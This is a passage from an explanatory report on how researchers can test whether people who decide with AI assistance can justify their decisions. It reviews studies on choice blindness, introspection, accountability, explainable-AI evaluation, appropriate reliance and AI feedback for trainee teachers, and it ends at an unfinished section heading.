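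Researchers can also run this check with software. Chen and colleagues wrote simple programs that used only surface features, such as length, and ran them on five public datasets for testing AI judges. The programs picked the preferred answer in 55% to 67% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. If a program can find the right options in a quiz by their length, the researchers should rewrite the options.

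Researchers need a different check for questions about what a piece of code does, because a good programmer can often answer them by reading the code. They could give the same snippets and questions to equally skilled people who hadn't worked on the program. The difference between the two groups' scores would measure how much the users had learned from their own work.

For open answers, researchers should subtract the score that outsiders get when they know only the final decision. If outsiders score 3 out of 10, an AI group's score of 4 falls to 1 and a control group's score of 6 falls to 3. The AI group has then shown only a third as much knowledge of the case as the control group, although its raw score was two-thirds as high.

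### Does the score measure the ability?

Scores can be consistent and impossible to get by guessing but still measure the wrong thing, such as writing skill. Educational researchers use the term "validity evidence" for evidence that a score measures what it is meant to. Among other things, they check whether experts score higher, whether the scores agree with other tests of the same ability, and whether results hold from one case to another.

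The evidence that scores rise with expertise is mixed. Gallagher and colleagues' second-year students averaged 48 out of 100 on one case and 41 on the other, while the more senior students in the larger study averaged 75. But the senior students had different cases, and they may have tried harder because they needed to pass the exam to graduate. Among physicians working without GPT-4 in Goh and colleagues' trial, the median score was 75% for those fully trained and 74% for those still in training. Perhaps the trainees reasoned about as well on these cases, but the result does little to show that the rubric measures expertise. The evidence is stronger for Balepur and colleagues' questions, since students who knew more about web programming beforehand understood their own code better in both groups.

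*Empirical comparison of three assessment instruments of clinical reasoning capability* (Covin, Longo and colleagues, 2020) tested whether different instruments agree. The researchers gave 234 medical students a 72-item multiple-choice test of how clinical findings change the likelihood of a diagnosis. Students then wrote notes about a patient. The researchers scored these with a checklist of 24 reasoning tasks, such as considering alternative diagnoses, and gave a point each time a student performed one. They used a separate rubric to score the short summary of the case. Sixteen students also wrote a note on a second patient, which the researchers scored with a broader rubric that also covered the patient's history, possible diagnoses and proposed tests.

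The scorers agreed well on each instrument, with values from 0.77 to 0.98. The instruments mostly didn't agree with one another:

| Correlation with | Multiple-choice test | Task checklist | Summary rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task checklist | 0.17 | – | – |
| Summary rubric | 0.11 | 0.16 | – |
| Note rubric (16 students) | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.15 |

Only the task checklist and the note rubric clearly gave similar results, but with 16 students the 95% interval for their correlation runs from about 0.3 to 0.9. Longer notes may also score higher on both, since the checklist counts repeated tasks.

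Noise alone is unlikely to explain the low correlations. Two instruments that measured the same ability with a reliability of 0.5 each would still correlate at about 0.5. Students had discussed the first patient in small groups before writing their notes, which may have made individual differences harder to detect. Still, Covin and colleagues' explanation that the instruments measure different parts of clinical reasoning is plausible, so researchers can't assume that a loss on one rubric would appear on another, even if both are meant to measure reasoning.

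A person's scores also vary from case to case. Students' oral scores on the two programming exercises at Bar-Ilan, described in the previous section, correlated at only 0.31. If all exercises correlated this weakly, a student would need to complete about nine for the average score to reach a reliability of 0.8. Researchers who compare groups can ask each person about just one or two decisions, but they should cover a range of decisions within each group. Otherwise they may mistake an effect specific to buying boxes for a general effect of AI.

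## Whether stated reasons are the real reasons

An answer can earn full marks even if the reasons it gives played no part in the decision. Suppose an employee orders from supplier B only because the assistant recommended it. When the manager asks about the order the next day, the employee remembers that A was slow and C looked more expensive, and gives those as the reasons. Both are relevant, and a scorer would give them the same points as reasons the employee had weighed before ordering. The employee may not be lying, since people often give plausible reasons for a choice without knowing what caused it.

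In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) made the classic case that the reasons people give may not be their real reasons. In one of their studies, 52 passers-by examined four pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left pair. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked.

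Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain a choice by working out what would plausibly lead someone to make it, rather than by remembering how they made it, so their explanations are right only when the real cause is obvious and plausible. In another of their studies, 152 students read an extract from a novel, and some got a version without a description of a baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to how moving students found the extract, but 86% of those who had read it said it had increased the impact. Students whose version had left it out predicted almost exactly the same effect, so the readers' reports were no more accurate than an outsider's guess.

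These studies can't show how often people are wrong about their reasons for ordinary decisions. Nisbett and Wilson say they chose situations largely because they expected people to be wrong about their reasons, and few decisions at work depend on which option is furthest to the right.

### Reasons for a choice one didn't make

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to identify individual people giving reasons that couldn't be the real ones. They showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the participant had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only 13% of the 354 swaps at once, and at most 26% even counting what they said in interviews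 afterwards. The researchers call this failure to notice choice blindness.

Some participants praised features that only the swapped face had. Others gave reasons that fit only their original choice, such as a smile when the woman in the swapped photograph looked solemn. Three raters who didn't know which photographs the experimenter had swapped found the reasons for swapped choices just as detailed, confident and emotional as the reasons for real ones. *How something can be said about telling more than we can know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) used software to compare the wording in a second experiment with 80 people and again found very few differences. A scorer who sees only the answer therefore has little chance of telling whether the person made it up.

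The effect extends beyond faces. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall et al. (2010) swapped jams and teas, and shoppers noticed no more than a third of the swaps. Even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, shoppers noticed no more than half.

These are all matters of taste, though, and nobody can be wrong about liking a face. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, used a task closer to working with AI. Fifty online workers each read 20 pairs of AI responses and picked the better one in each, a kind of judgement that companies use to train language models. After ten of these choices, they saw one response again, with a heading saying that they had selected it, and explained why it was better. In four of the ten cases, it was the response they had rejected. Their explanations fell into four groups:

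| What people wrote after a swap | Share of 200 swaps |
|---|---|
| An objection that this wasn't their choice | 9% |
| Reasons that fit the response they had really chosen | 34.5% |
| Reasons that fit the response on the screen | 21% |
| Vague praise that could fit either | 35.5% |

In about a fifth of cases, people clearly invented reasons for a choice they hadn't made. One person had chosen an answer explaining that people call Lucifer the morning star because of the planet Venus. The page then showed the other answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, and the person praised it as "specific and accurate".

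The 9% also understates how many people noticed something. Eleven of the 50 objected at least once, and nine others described the swap only in a questionnaire at the end. Some of those who gave reasons for their real choice may have noticed without objecting, or may not have reread the response. Language models did most of the sorting, so the exact shares are somewhat uncertain.

Many of the workers probably had no strong preference. They agreed with the existing ratings of the same responses only 56% of the time, when chance would give 50%. An employee who has just spent $2,000 would be more likely to object if a manager named the wrong supplier, but someone who accepts or rejects dozens of AI suggestions a day is in much the same position as Wu's workers.

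### When people do know how they chose

People can often report accurately how they chose between options that differ in a few obvious respects. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), people made 100 choices between two rental homes or two films. The options varied in nine attributes, such as a home's size and the traffic nearby. Participants then rated how much each attribute had mattered to them. For the average participant, these ratings correlated with the weights that best explained their choices at 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and at 0.57 for films. Other people who saw all of a participant's choices described how that participant chose less accurately, which suggests that participants knew something about their choices that outsiders couldn't infer.

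About half of the participants in the studies of homes relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report. But without those participants, the correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82.

Choosing a box supplier is more like choosing a home than choosing between identical stockings, because price and delivery time are obvious reasons to prefer one supplier. However, Morris and colleagues tested only whether people knew how the attributes in front of them influenced their choices. An employee could correctly report that price mattered more than speed without realising that they would have ordered from supplier C if the assistant had recommended it. To discover that, researchers would have to randomly vary the recommendation and compare what people order.

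Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) found more mixed results in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*. Fifty people repeatedly chose which of two emails they would rather have AI help with. Their choices depended mainly on how much effort the email would take to write, and hardly at all on how urgent it was, but afterwards they ranked urgency as the most important factor. Lai and colleagues call this a complete inversion, which is too strong, because people ranked effort almost as high as urgency, with average ranks of 2.18 and 2.06.

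The way researchers ask may also matter. *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?* (Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues, 2013) repeated the experiment with faces on 30 students. After some choices, the interviewer left the photograph face down and spent 17 to 45 minutes asking how the student had looked at the faces and decided, without asking why. Students detected 80% of the swaps after these interviews and 33% otherwise. But the interviewer knew which photographs were swaps, and spending half an hour recalling a face might simply strengthen the memory of it. Still, asking "How did you decide?" before showing people their decision again is an easy precaution.

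### Defending a choice without knowing what caused it

"Why did you choose B?" can mean "What led you to choose B?" or "What reasons support B?" A justification test concerns the second question. If A takes six weeks and the company needs the boxes in three, that is a reason against A even if the employee first thought of it when the manager asked. Nisbett and Wilson's findings concern the first question, and not everyone accepts their conclusion. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that researchers have confused the causes of a decision with the process of deciding. On that view, a shopper might correctly report having judged one pair of stockings the softest without knowing that its position made it seem softest.

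Reasons that people find afterwards can therefore be good ones, but only if they favour the chosen option over the others. If an employee defends B because it arrives on time, but would defend C just as readily because it does too, they have given no reason to prefer either.

For some purposes, it doesn't matter how the person reached the decision. A manager deciding whether to keep the order needs to know whether it is sound. A colleague taking over the account needs a correct explanation, and a programmer maintaining code needs to understand it now. A justification test is useful in these cases even if people think of every reason during the test.

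A good answer is much weaker evidence that someone oversaw an AI properly, since a physician who finds excellent reasons for a treatment only the next day did not protect the patient. A good answer also doesn't predict what someone will do next time. If the employee really chose B because the assistant recommended it, they will probably follow the next recommendation too, even if it is bad.

The test also can't rule out a motive that people hide or don't recognise. A hiring manager might reject an applicant because of a foreign name and cite a lack of experience. The applicant may lack experience, but so may the person who got the job. The manager might defend each decision well, and only a comparison of many decisions would reveal the bias.

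An official who refuses a permit on software's advice is an intermediate case. The stated reason gives the applicant something to dispute, but if the official thought of it only to defend the advice, disproving it may just prompt the official to look for another.

### Telling repetition from understanding

People who have used an assistant can often repeat the reasons it gave them instead of inventing their own. This isn't a problem if they understand those reasons, but they may have memorised only the wording. Even removing the comments from students' code can't prevent that, so researchers need to ask questions that the assistant didn't already answer.

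One such question changes a fact and asks whether the decision still stands. This is easier than "What would change your mind?", since people don't have to think of the condition themselves, but it is also harder to evade. For the box order, the researcher could tell the employee to assume that B's $2,000 includes shipping, then ask about these changes one at a time:

| Change | Best supplier |
|---|---|
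| The company can wait seven weeks | A |
| The boxes have to arrive within ten days | C |
| C cuts its price from $2,150 to $2,050 | B |
| A cuts its delivery time from six weeks to four | B |

The decision changes in the first two cases and stays the same in the last two. It matters to include both kinds because an employee who always sticks with B gets only two right. An employee who guesses correctly in the first two cases but names whichever supplier the question mentions in the last two also gets only two right. Someone who picks at random among the three suppliers has about a 1% chance of getting all four right.

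Researchers could also adapt Morris and colleagues' method by giving people many versions of the supplier quotes and checking whether their choices match their stated reasons. An employee who says the deadline was decisive but keeps choosing suppliers who would miss it was probably repeating a phrase.

Researchers can also ask users which of their reasons is weakest. An assistant that recommends B will usually list several points in its favour without saying which matters least. An employee who understands the comparison might answer, "The two-week delivery, because C is faster." One who has only memorised the list has to guess, and asking why that reason is the weakest will usually expose the guess. People can evade the question by naming a harmless weakness, such as not having had much time, so the researcher should ask them to choose among the reasons they have already given. The question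 also works less well if the assistant discussed the weaknesses of its own recommendation, as many now do.

The researcher can also swap the decision, for instance by asking, "Why did you go with C?" An employee who objects remembers what they chose, but may not remember why. One who defends C with reasons that would also fit B gives the researcher good reason to doubt the earlier answers. Silence is harder to interpret, because people may notice the mistake but be too polite to correct a manager. Keeping the right supplier and swapping the reason would be more informative, as in "So you chose B because it was the fastest." To object to that, the employee has to know how B compared with C.

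Swaps don't have to involve deception. Vogel, in a thesis at Lund University, found that people miss false feedback about their choices even when told to look for it, so researchers can warn everyone that some of the statements will be wrong. They should also leave swaps until the end, because swaps changed people's later preferences among faces, and even their voting intentions, in earlier experiments cited by Wu.

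These questions have different weaknesses, so it makes sense to use more than one. Questions that change a fact are probably best for decisions with clear criteria, since the answers are easy to score and people can't get them right by remembering the recommendation. They are less useful where experts would disagree about what the change implies, and researchers would then have to score people's explanations as well.

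### How having to give reasons changes the decision

People who have to explain a decision may decide differently, as Tao and colleagues found with students who judged AI suggestions. Psychologists have studied this effect as accountability, the expectation of having to justify oneself to others. In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed when it reduces bias, makes no difference or makes bias worse. Tetlock said in an interview with Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability don't improve judgement. In the forms that do, people expect before they decide that someone they respect, whose views they don't know, will question them. They also feel no pressure to defend what they have already said or done.

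*Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) shows why these conditions matter. The researchers asked 325 people for their views on four political issues, including capital punishment. Some answered anonymously, while the others expected to justify their views to another participant. Some of this second group were told that the other participant was liberal, some that the participant was conservative, and some were told neither. Half of the 325 people wrote down their thoughts before stating their positions, and half afterwards.

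The researchers rated how complex these thoughts were. Someone who wrote only that executions are barbaric got a low rating. Someone who also found certain crimes unforgivable, but worried about executing an innocent person, got a higher one. People reacted to accountability in three ways:

- If they knew the other person's views, they moved their own towards them.
- If they didn't know those views and hadn't yet taken a position, they thought in more complex ways and anticipated objections.
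- If they had already taken a position, they mostly looked for reasons why it was right.

The same could easily happen at work. An employee might learn to say they followed the assistant's advice because their manager loves the assistant, or reject good advice because their manager distrusts it. *Do the Right Thing*, a study of advertising professionals, found that having to justify decisions can lead managers to favour whatever their own department finds acceptable. In an agency, the research department may prefer numbers, while the creative department may prefer personal judgement.

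The third reaction is a problem for justification tests because the tests take place after the decision, when people are inclined to defend it. An employee may know that C is faster but not mention it because it makes the order look worse. AI users might also be less defensive, since they can blame the assistant. They would then admit more weaknesses than the control group, and researchers could mistake this for better understanding. This is speculative, but researchers could check by asking both groups how responsible they feel for the decision. They can also reduce defensiveness by giving points for naming weaknesses and using an interviewer who has no stake in the result and reveals no opinion.

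*Decision making and accountability* describes a review of five decades of experiments, which found that accountability consistently makes people look for more relevant information and put more effort into deciding. But more effort doesn't guarantee a better decision, especially if people spend it defending themselves.

What people expect to be judged on also matters. The same article favours judging people on how they decide rather than on how things turn out. But *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* found that forecasters in a tournament were more accurate when they were judged on both than when they were judged only on their process. A company that rewards employees only for well-argued decisions may therefore get better arguments without getting the best decisions.

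### When to ask

A surprise test after the decision shows what people can justify after ordinary use of an AI, but not whether they had reasons when they decided. That matters in a study of oversight. To find out, researchers could ask a random part of each group for their reasons just before the decision. If a reason appears only in the next day's answer, the person probably thought of it afterwards, although some people will have left reasons they already had out of their first answer.

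This also shows how much the question changes the decision. Suppose 60% of the employees who have to give reasons before ordering choose C, and 45% of the other employees do. Asking for reasons has then changed the decisions of at least 15 in every 100 employees. Researchers should analyse the two groups' follow-up answers separately, because writing down a reason makes it easier to remember the next day.

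A company that wants better decisions should ask before the employee settles on a supplier, without revealing which one the manager prefers. If it makes this a permanent rule, the question becomes part of how its employees normally use the assistant, so a justification test there should include it.

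## How the results compare with satisfaction and accuracy

Experiments that measured more than one of satisfaction, accuracy and the ability to justify decisions found that these outcomes often differ. A satisfaction survey or a count of correct decisions is therefore not a reliable substitute for a justification test, though both take less work. For a justification test, researchers have to write questions and a rubric, take the AI away and find people to score the answers.

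### How studies of explainable AI measure understanding

*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 97 user studies of explainable AI. By the review's classification, ten measured satisfaction, usually by asking people how far they agreed with statements about the AI or its explanations. In 22 studies, researchers asked participants how well they understood the AI, and in 25 they tested that understanding. Only nine studies did both, so most of these researchers couldn't have noticed if participants misjudged their own understanding.

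Researchers usually test understanding with forward simulation or a quiz. In forward simulation, participants see a new case and predict what the AI will do, for instance whether a bank's AI will approve a loan. A quiz might ask whether the applicant's income or age affected the AI's decision more.

Both methods test whether people understand the AI rather than their own decision. An employee might correctly predict that the assistant will always recommend the cheapest supplier that can meet the deadline, and still not know that supplier B charges extra for shipping.

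People can also do well at forward simulation without understanding the AI. If a bank's AI makes the right decision 90% of the time, a loan officer who knows which applicants should get a loan can predict 90% of its decisions. Researchers should therefore include cases that the AI gets wrong and report the results on those cases separately.

Rong and colleagues found that explanations generally made people feel they understood more but had mixed effects on their test results. Explanations may reassure people more than they inform them, or a quiz with only a few questions may be too imprecise to detect a small improvement.

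### Ratings that didn't predict performance

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known warning against relying on ratings and forward simulation. Participants saw 24 photographs of meals. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of each meal's nutrients, and it was wrong about six meals. It explained its answers either by showing four similar meals with known fat content or by listing the main ingredients it had recognised. Every participant saw each type of explanation for half of the meals.

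In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answers. The researchers told them each meal's true fat content, so someone who ignored the explanations and always gave the true answer would have predicted the AI correctly 75% of the time. In another experiment, people judged the meals for themselves with the AI's recommendation and explanation on the screen, which is much closer to how people use such a system.

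People who predicted the AI's answers trusted and preferred the AI that showed similar plates. People who made their own decisions trusted and preferred the one that listed ingredients, but they were better at recognising the AI's errors when they saw similar plates. Choosing the explanation this second group preferred would therefore have made errors harder for them to catch.

Buçinca and colleagues suggest that the two tasks gave different results because predicting the AI's answer forces people to study its explanation. When people make their own decision, they can ignore the explanation, and many probably do. A surprise justification test avoids changing how people use the AI, because they use it in their usual way before the test. Asking them to think aloud while they decide does not avoid this, as Buçinca and colleagues found signs in a third study that thinking aloud made people put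 more effort into the task than they otherwise would.

Explanations can also make an AI seem more capable than it is. Sieker, Junker and colleagues (2024), in *The Illusion of Competence*, had 160 people rate AI systems that answered questions about pictures. For half the questions, the researchers secretly gave the AI a black-and-white version of the picture, and it answered incorrectly. Half the participants saw only the answers, while the others also saw explanations, some of which mentioned colours the AI couldn't have seen. Explanations generally made people rate the AI as more competent, whether or not it had seen the colours, although the researchers had expected them to help people notice the AI's problem with colour.

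People can also overestimate their own understanding. In what psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth, people believe they understand how something works until they have to explain it. Chromik and colleagues found this illusion among users of explainable AI in 2021. According to *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), people who saw explanations of individual AI outputs overestimated how well they understood the system, especially if they weren't experts in the subject. They rated their understanding lower after it was tested.

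Researchers who ask about felt understanding should therefore record whether they asked before or after a test. They could also ask both times. If an employee is sure they can defend the order but much less sure after the manager's questions, the drop shows how much their confidence changed, not that the second rating is correct.

### Explanations that explain nothing

Shymanski and colleagues tested whether satisfaction ratings can distinguish a real explanation from an empty one. They recruited 189 people in the US to choose when hypothetical people should claim Social Security, the US public pension. Those who claim later get larger monthly payments but for fewer years, so the best age depends largely on how long they will live. Marriage complicates the choice.

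Everyone practised on ten cases and saw the best age to claim after each one. A third of the participants also received a real explanation, for example that a person with a long lifespan should claim later to get larger monthly payments. Another third received a placebic explanation, which sounds like an explanation but adds no information, for example that claiming at 70 would bring the same person the most benefits in the long run. The others received no explanation. All three groups then did ten new cases without explanations.

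In the test, people who had received real explanations missed the best age by an average of 2.52 years, compared with 3.05 years for those who had received placebic ones. The difference is about 0.6 standard deviations, calculated from the published figures. Yet the two groups were almost equally satisfied with the AI. Shymanski and colleagues could rule out a difference of half a point or more on the seven-point scale, but only narrowly (p = 0.048).

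The group without explanations missed by 2.87 years. Its error wasn't significantly different from that of the group with real explanations (p = 0.07), although people with real explanations earned significantly higher bonuses for accuracy. The experiment is therefore better evidence that satisfaction ratings can fail to reveal an empty explanation than that real explanations help.

The satisfaction questions may have made this result more likely. Two of the three statements were about enjoying the AI or the collaboration with it, and people can enjoy using an assistant that teaches them nothing. Participants also rated whether the explanations had helped them understand the cases, which is closer to felt understanding. These ratings were about 0.3 standard deviations higher for real explanations (p = 0.09). With 63 people per group, the study could easily have missed a real difference of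 that size, so it doesn't show that felt understanding is as uninformative as satisfaction.

People who said the explanations had helped them also tended to make smaller errors in the test, with a correlation of −0.32. But they gave their ratings after the test, which had shown them their error and bonus for every answer. Some probably credited the explanations because they knew they had done well. To find out whether ratings predict performance, researchers would need to collect the ratings before the test.

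For the box order, "B offers the best overall value" would be a placebic explanation. An employee might be happy with it but couldn't use it to tell the manager why B was better than A. The Social Security experiment supports this only indirectly, because participants chose ages for new cases and never had to explain their choices.

### Effort that people don't notice

Some researchers ask people to rate how hard they worked, on the theory that people who put more effort into a task understand it better. Stadler and colleagues used such ratings to explain why students who had researched sunscreen with ChatGPT gave fewer reasons than students who had used Google. But people may judge their own effort poorly.

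In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, White, Rose and colleagues (2026) measured effort differently. Twenty computer science students read six short Java programs, with access to Google's Gemini for three of them. Every few seconds, a small motor on the student's shoulder or arm vibrated, and the student pressed a button as quickly as possible. People respond more slowly when another task takes up more of their attention. Researchers have long used this method to measure how much a task distracts drivers.

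The students' reactions were 11.2% slower on the programs they read with AI, even after the researchers excluded periods when the students were typing. But the students didn't rate these tasks as significantly more demanding or difficult. After reading each program, they answered four multiple-choice questions about it without AI, and their reactions were still 6.9% slower if they had read the program with AI.

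White and colleagues conclude that students didn't notice the extra effort. That is plausible, but a study of only 20 students could have missed a modest difference in the ratings. The paper's title also suggests that the tasks felt easier with AI, which the ratings don't establish.

It is also unclear why the questions took extra effort. The program stayed on the screen during the questions, so students who had read Gemini's explanation instead of the code may have been reading parts of the code properly for the first time. About a quarter of participants described relying on the AI's explanations in this way, and one said they had "almost exclusively read the LLM output instead of the code". The extra effort could therefore mean that these students had understood less beforehand, but it could also reflect fatigue from switching between the code and the chatbot.

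The quiz questions were too easy to reveal much of a difference in what students understood. Students averaged 3.22 out of 4 with AI and 3.23 without it, and they got full marks on about half of the programs. Reaction times and students' ratings of their own effort can't replace a harder test of understanding.

### Feeling that the work is one's own

Felt ownership seems closer to justification, and some people define ownership in terms of justification. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) had 24 people write short texts on topics such as nuclear power. Each person wrote one text alone, one with an ordinary chatbot, and six with chatbots that made it harder to hand the work over to them. One of these chatbots, Elenchus, only asked questions, and another, User Echo, made people write their own answer before it replied.

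When the researchers asked what ownership meant, one participant said a text was theirs if they would "know exactly what answer to give" in a quiz about it. But 17 people mentioned how much of the work they had done themselves, and 14 mentioned whether the ideas were theirs. Someone can meet either standard without being able to defend the text against an objection. A person can also defend an idea that came from an AI. A single question about ownership therefore measures different things in different people.

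After each text, participants rated their sense of ownership from 1 to 5. At the end of the session, they did 50 arithmetic problems and then tried to reproduce what they had written. Two researchers scored their recall from 0 to 1.

For texts written with the ordinary chatbot, participants' ownership ratings averaged 2.00 and their recall scores averaged 0.38, against 4.71 and 0.88 for texts written alone. Elenchus raised both measures compared with the ordinary chatbot, ownership by 2.25 points and recall by 0.40. User Echo raised ownership by 1.04 points but didn't significantly improve recall. In the interviews, participants named it second most often of the six unusual chatbots as the one that gave them the greatest sense of ownership.

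Perhaps people felt that the text was theirs because they had stated their opinion first, even if the chatbot supplied most of the wording. The study had only 24 participants, so it may have missed a small improvement in memory. Someone who can't remember the text may also still be able to defend it. To test whether people who feel more ownership of a text are better able to justify their position, researchers would have to ask participants for their reasons and the best objection to their position.

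### Trust and appropriate reliance

Trust ratings have a similar weakness, because people may trust an AI for reasons unrelated to how well it works. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment in which people trusted a biased model almost ten times as much when its explanations hid the bias as when they revealed it.

In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people followed good AI advice and rejected bad advice. They argue that trust ratings can't replace such measurements. People may trust an AI because it tends to agree with them, or distrust it but have to use it anyway. Agreement rates, which researchers recorded in eight of the experiments, are also a poor substitute, because someone who accepts all advice will agree with the AI even when it is wrong.

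Researchers don't agree on how to measure appropriate reliance. Raees and Papangelis describe three approaches:

- The traditional view compares the AI's advice with the person's final decision. Following wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance.
- The appropriateness view also takes account of what the person decided before seeing the advice. It counts only cases in which either the person or the AI was right at first, but not both.
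- The dominance view classifies every combination of first decision, advice and final decision by whether the AI's influence helped or did harm.

The choice can make a large difference. Suppose an employee chooses suppliers for 80 orders and then sees the assistant's advice, which is always correct. The employee had already picked the right supplier for 70 orders, keeps those choices, and switches to the right supplier for 6 of the other 10. On the traditional view, the employee followed correct advice in 76 of 80 cases, or 95%, but 70 of those 76 were orders for which the employee didn't need the assistant. On the appropriateness view, only the 10 disagreements count, and the employee followed correct advice in 60% of them.

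The appropriateness view is more informative, but it requires people to decide before they see the advice, as they did in 20 of the 22 experiments. Deciding first can change how people use the AI. In another experiment that Buçinca and colleagues cite, people performed best when they had to make a preliminary decision before seeing the AI's recommendation. A company that measures appropriateness this way could therefore overestimate how well its employees use advice that they normally see first.

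None of these approaches records why people followed or rejected the advice. The students in Tao and colleagues' experiment who rejected an invented theory only because it didn't fit their hypothesis would get full credit. Splitting accuracy by whether the AI was right, as some studies of seeded errors do, has the same limitation.

### Right decisions with wrong reasons

*Guessing right* (Braun, Borrmann and colleagues, 2019) examined how often people reach the right decision for the wrong reasons when no AI is involved. In 2017, 148 medical students in Munich worked through up to 15 simulated patients, most of whom were short of breath. The students could look at records such as blood tests and X-rays, then had to give a final diagnosis and justify it.

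They got 1,135 of 2,080 diagnoses right. Braun and colleagues sorted the explanations for these correct diagnoses into three groups:

| Explanation of a correct diagnosis | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No false statement | 1,042 | 92% |
| At least one objective mistake, such as misreading a heart trace | 80 | 7% |
| The student said it was a guess | 13 | 1% |

The share with good reasons is probably lower than 92%, so accuracy is probably a worse substitute for a justification test than these figures suggest. An explanation counted as a guess only if the student admitted guessing, and few people will do that when asked for reasons. Although the researchers had decided in advance which findings an explanation should include, they defined a correct explanation mainly as one without false statements, so a cautious student could do well by saying little.

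For a patient with heart failure, 30% of the students who made the right diagnosis didn't explain it correctly, compared with 0% to 14% for the other patients. These errors weren't more common in cases that students found harder to diagnose, so researchers can't use accuracy to predict where the reasons will be wrong.

More importantly, the students had to reach the diagnosis themselves. Each patient had several plausible diagnoses, so the students usually needed some sound reasons to choose the right one. A student with an AI could copy the correct diagnosis without having any reasons, so the link Braun and colleagues found between accuracy and good reasons may be much weaker among people who use AI.

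Even without AI, people can give accurate answers while reasoning poorly, which researchers can detect by checking for what is missing as well as what is false. Staal and colleagues scored several parts of medical students' diagnoses, each out of 10. Students averaged 8.21 for listing possible diagnoses and 7.45 for the final diagnosis, but only 3.9 for linking the patient's symptoms and test results to each possibility.

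Students could get full marks for the final diagnosis by choosing one correct answer, but to get full marks for justification they had to find every link that experts considered necessary. A shorter list of required links would have raised the justification score, so the gap of about 3.5 points doesn't mean that students were half as good at justifying as at diagnosing.

Changes in the scores are more informative. Over 10 or 11 cases with feedback, the average justification score rose from 3.13 to 4.40, while the score for the final diagnosis didn't change significantly. Second-year students also justified their diagnoses better than first-year students (4.14 points compared with 3.67) but weren't significantly more accurate. The final diagnoses alone would have shown little sign that students were learning.

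Some of the improvement may have come from learning how to fill in the form. Students in the same year also did the cases in the same order, so decisions on the later cases may have been easier to justify. But the order differed between the two years, so easier cases are less likely to explain the whole increase.

### Feedback that improved reasons but not decisions

Three German experiments offer a more direct comparison because researchers randomly assigned trainee teachers to different kinds of feedback, then measured both accuracy and justification quality. The trainees explained what problem a pupil might have, as in Bauer and colleagues' study of dyslexia and ADHD. The researchers compared AI feedback on each trainee's own explanation with expert feedback that was the same for everyone.

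Sailer, Bauer and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive feedback from artificial neural networks facilitates pre-service teachers' diagnostic reasoning*, ran the first of these with 178 trainees. Sixty practised alone, and the rest practised in pairs. (The 60 are probably the same trainees as in Bauer and colleagues' study, so the two results aren't independent.) Everyone then diagnosed two more pupils alone and without feedback, and scorers checked each explanation for the correct diagnosis and six important pieces of evidence. After adjustment for prior knowledge and time spent on the material, the results were:

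| How trainees had practised | Correct diagnoses | Evidence mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, with an expert's solution | 74% | 33% |
| Alone, with AI feedback | 80% | 43% |
| In pairs, with an expert's solution | 32% | 35% |
| In pairs, with AI feedback | 71% | 45% |

AI feedback raised the share of evidence mentioned by 10 percentage points, from about two of the six pieces to a little over two and a half. Among trainees who had worked alone, it had no statistically significant effect on accuracy. But the published standard errors give a 95% interval from 11 points less accurate to 23 points more accurate, so the experiment doesn't show that accuracy stayed the same.

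By contrast, the trainees who had worked in pairs with an expert's solution made far fewer correct diagnoses than the others but mentioned about as much evidence as those who had worked alone with the same solution. Researchers who scored only the evidence would have missed the difference in accuracy. Sailer and colleagues think these pairs may have concentrated on discussing the evidence without settling on a diagnosis. Some trainees may also have known the diagnosis but not written it down, because they were asked to justify it but not explicitly told to state it.

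Bauer, Sailer and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based adaptive feedback in simulations for teacher education*, repeated the comparison with 332 trainees in regular online courses at five universities, and added a control group that didn't practise on the simulated pupils. Trainees who had practised with AI feedback again justified their judgements better than those who had practised with an expert's solution, and also better than the control group. Those who had practised with the expert's solution didn't justify their judgements significantly better than the control group. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between any of the three groups.

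In the third experiment, reported in *Effects of adaptive feedback generated by a large language model* (Kinder, Briese and colleagues, 2025), 269 trainees received either ChatGPT's comments on their first answer or an expert's standard feedback, then did a second writing task. ChatGPT's feedback improved the quality of their justifications but had no significant effect on the accuracy of their decisions. Trainees also found it more useful and interesting. A satisfaction survey would therefore have ranked ChatGPT's feedback higher, as the justification scores did, while accuracy scores would have shown no significant difference.

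Together, these experiments are good evidence that people can learn to give better reasons without becoming noticeably more accurate. If the researchers had measured only accuracy, they would probably have concluded that AI feedback was no better than an expert's solution for trainees who work alone. Stadler and colleagues' sunscreen experiment showed that a decline in the quality of people's reasons can go unnoticed in the same way.

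The size of the improvement is harder to interpret. In the first experiment, the AI told trainees which symptoms they had left out, and the scorers then counted the symptoms each trainee mentioned. Trainees may have learned to write down more of what they had already noticed. Those who received ChatGPT's feedback also wrote longer texts, which gave them more chances to earn points. Writing down the evidence is useful to a school psychologist who has to decide what to do next, but it doesn't necessarily mean trainees understood the pupils better. These experiments also tested people on new cases, not on decisions that an AI had helped them make.

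### When a cheaper measure is enough

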